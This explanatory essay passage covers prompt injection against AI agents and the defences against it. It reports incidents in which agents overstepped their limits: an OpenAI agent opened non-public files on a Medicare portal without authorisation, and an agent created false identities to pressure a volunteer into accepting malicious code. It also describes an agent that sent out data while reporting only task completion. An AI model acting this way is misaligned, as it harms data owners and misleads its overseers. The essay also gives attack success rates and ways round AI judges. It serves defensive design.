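Newer models vary just as much. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on one benchmark:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
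|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The figure for Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent on a single attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Both results come from Anthropic, which makes the model. If the 129 scenarios were independent samples of the attacks an agent might face, a true success rate of 2.3 per cent would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

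A low rate for one attempt is less comforting when attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.2 per cent, the formula gives 3.0 per cent for 15 attempts, compared with 2.0 per cent in the benchmark. Attempts on the same target probably aren't independent, since an agent that resists one attack is likely to resist similar ones. For 1,000 planted comments, the formula gives 86 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, but an attacker who can post comments for free can keep trying for a long time.

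*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, reports a much higher average, with an AI judge rating 19.6 per cent of attack runs as compromised and a second scoring method giving 15.4 per cent. By the AI judge's count, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview followed the attacker in 41.9 per cent of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4 per cent. Haiku was still unreliable under attack, completing 52.6 per cent of its ordinary tasks, down from 75.0 per cent.

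Faults in the test can matter more than differences between models. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports that the attack success rate for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 62.8 per cent to zero after the test software was corrected. Some of the planted text had never reached the model, and the old scoring had counted some failed attacks as successful. In the corrected test, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none.

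Results also don't carry over well from one kind of tool to another. Sambrook and Sovio gave three models tool descriptions containing published attack text, and the models complied with it in 37 to 48 per cent of trials. When the researchers rewrote the same attacks for tools that sign documents, the rate fell to between 3 and 9 per cent. A company that wants to know how likely agent C is to leak orders would have to test C with the company's own tools.

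### What a known key is good for

Software has been signed for longer than agent requests have, and its history shows that a valid signature can accompany bad conduct. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, installed drivers with valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker that hadn't written them. In July 2010, the certificate authority revoked Realtek's certificate. The next day, researchers identified another Stuxnet driver, signed with a certificate belonging to JMicron, a second Taiwanese firm.

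Attackers can sign under their own names instead of stealing someone else's. As Metere (2026) writes in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, "a valid certificate for evil.example is still a valid certificate." Agent C also signs with its own key, but its operator is honest. In all these cases, the signature shows only whose key was used, which gives the company a starting point for finding out who is responsible.

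The argument for requiring a known identity is that it gives the company more options after something goes wrong. The company has a firm to contact or sue, and it can delete C's key from its register so that C's next request for an order fails. If the company has kept a record of C's requests, it can also find out whose orders C fetched and warn those customers instead of all 50,000.

All of this depends on someone noticing. If C can make *r* calls a minute and each returns one address, then

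addresses lost ≤ *r* × (minutes until someone notices + minutes until revocation takes effect).

A limit of 30 calls a minute would allow 86,400 calls if no one noticed for two days, more than enough to collect every customer's address. A server that stores revocation lists for five minutes would add only 150 calls. A limit of 100 calls an hour would reduce the two-day total to 4,800. The company would gain much more from a lower limit and an alarm for unusual use than from faster revocation.

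The agent's user may not notice an attack. In the tests on leading models in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, one attack succeeded, and the agent sent out the data but reported only that it had finished its ordinary task. Nguyen and Husain tried a simple server-side alarm that flagged any request reading private data from two or more offices. It caught the attack that combined such data, but it also flagged a legitimate task that needed data from both offices. They chose to send these cases for review instead of blocking them.

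Liability influences the operator rather than the model. If C's operator must pay for a leak, it has more reason to choose a model with a 2 per cent failure rate over one with 20 per cent, or to limit where C may send data. The earlier "contracted" tier for payment records would be a natural place for a liability term. The term is worth little if the operator is a shell company with no assets, which is one reason to check more than a domain name before agreeing to it.

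Another problem with blaming C's operator is that somebody else planted the comment. The company's receipts record C but not the customer who wrote the comment. The order form had no minimum tier, and that customer may have used a throwaway email address. The company would also have to justify its choice to return strangers' comments through the same tool as private addresses.

### Limits on where data can go

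A minimum tier resembles the Bell-LaPadula model's reading rule but leaves out its writing rule, which keeps secrets out of less protected files. That rule forbids what happened in the Supabase demonstration, where the assistant read private tables and then wrote to a ticket that an outsider could see.

Applied to an agent, a simple version keeps track of the most sensitive item the agent has read in a session and compares it with the recipient:

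send allowed if and only if level(recipient) ≥ highest level read in the session.

Suppose the company puts public articles at level 0, order totals at 1, addresses at 2 and payment records at 3. Once C has read an address, it can't post anything to a level 0 page. The check doesn't depend on whether C is following a planted instruction, so a cleverly worded instruction can't get around it.

A single scale of levels is again too crude. Ms Jones may see her own address and Mr Smith may see his, so both are level 2 recipients, and the rule would let C send Ms Jones's address to Mr Smith. The company needs to label each item with the person whose data it is. C could then answer Mr Smith only if all the private data it had read in that session was his.

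Labels also accumulate. If C looks up three customers in one session, it can't safely answer any of them, even to give the shop's opening hours. Starting a new session for each customer solves this, provided C doesn't carry notes from one session to the next. An agent that must compare customers would need something else, such as a person who approves exceptions.

Companies have begun to build such controls. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft design that limits information flow to block indirect prompt injection. Metere proposes that each MCP server publish a signed statement of the most sensitive data it is cleared to handle. The agent's software would check this statement first and refuse any server cleared below the level the task requires. This reverses the minimum tier, because the agent checks the server. It leaves a similar gap,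 because it doesn't inspect what the agent sends to a server it has accepted.

The example company can't enforce such limits alone. It can see the calls that C makes to its server, but not what C reads elsewhere or where C sends the results. C's operator has to enforce the limits, and the company has to take the operator's word that it does, require it by contract, or ask for attestation of C's software.

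The company can avoid giving C all the ingredients at once. It could move the comments from `query_orders` to a separate tool, then refuse payment records to any key that had used that tool in the past hour. This rule needs signatures, because an anonymous caller could read the comments and return under a new identity. It would also need to apply to all of an operator's keys together, or the operator's comment-reading agent could pass the planted text to one that reads payments.

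Sambrook and Sovio tested another kind of limit, which fixes the task before the agent reads anything. In their document-signing system, the operator first recorded the hash of the document it wanted signed, and the system would sign only that document. With this and their other checks in place, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 18.1 per cent to zero. For reads, the company could set the day's delivery list each morning and let the courier's agent fetch only those 40 addresses, though a planted instruction could still make the agent leak some of them.

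Many jobs can't be fixed in advance, including most customer questions. For these, Sambrook and Sovio used an AI model to judge whether each request matched what the user had asked for. The judge caught a substitute document with an unrelated name but approved one called `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` in all 60 trials. In a separate test with an open-ended instruction, the judge approved all 264 signing requests, and the attacks failed only because the system then sent the requests to a person. That result assumes the person looks carefully and refuses.

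Their system also marks a session as tainted, meaning that it may contain an attacker's text, when the agent fetches a web page. Reading a local file doesn't taint the session, since the operator controls the folder. The company shouldn't copy that distinction for its orders, because strangers wrote the comments stored in its own database.

### Two incidents in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

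The agent does not appear to have faced a tier check. In an email to the agency, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI said the agent had used the public reporting interface "without a private account or password". A minimum tier for the private files alone might not have helped, because the agent got past the portal's restrictions through a flaw in the server, as can happen with the faulty read limits described earlier. Australia's prime minister said that blocks had told the agent "no", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The public accounts don't make clear what those blocks checked or whether the agent ever identified itself as OpenAI's.

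A required signature could still have helped the investigation. The government didn't know about the breach until OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days later. If the portal had accepted only signed requests, the agency could have traced the breach to OpenAI in June, but only if somebody had read the logs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its own systems missed the breach. Requiring signatures would also have shut out people who wanted public statistics without registering a key.

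In July, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project, but the volunteer refused.

According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, the agent had created an account on GitHub, the site where many such projects keep their code. But an account shows only that someone signed up. The published reports don't make clear what GitHub checked when the agent did so, and AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests. Nothing in the reports suggests that the project required a contributor to prove who it was or who ran it.

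A minimum tier might have made the invented supporters useless, since none of them would have had a key that the project recognised. It would also have excluded a first-time volunteer with a genuine fix. The project could instead let anyone propose code and require a recognised key only from those who approve it, but that would leave the decision with the person the agent was trying to pressure.
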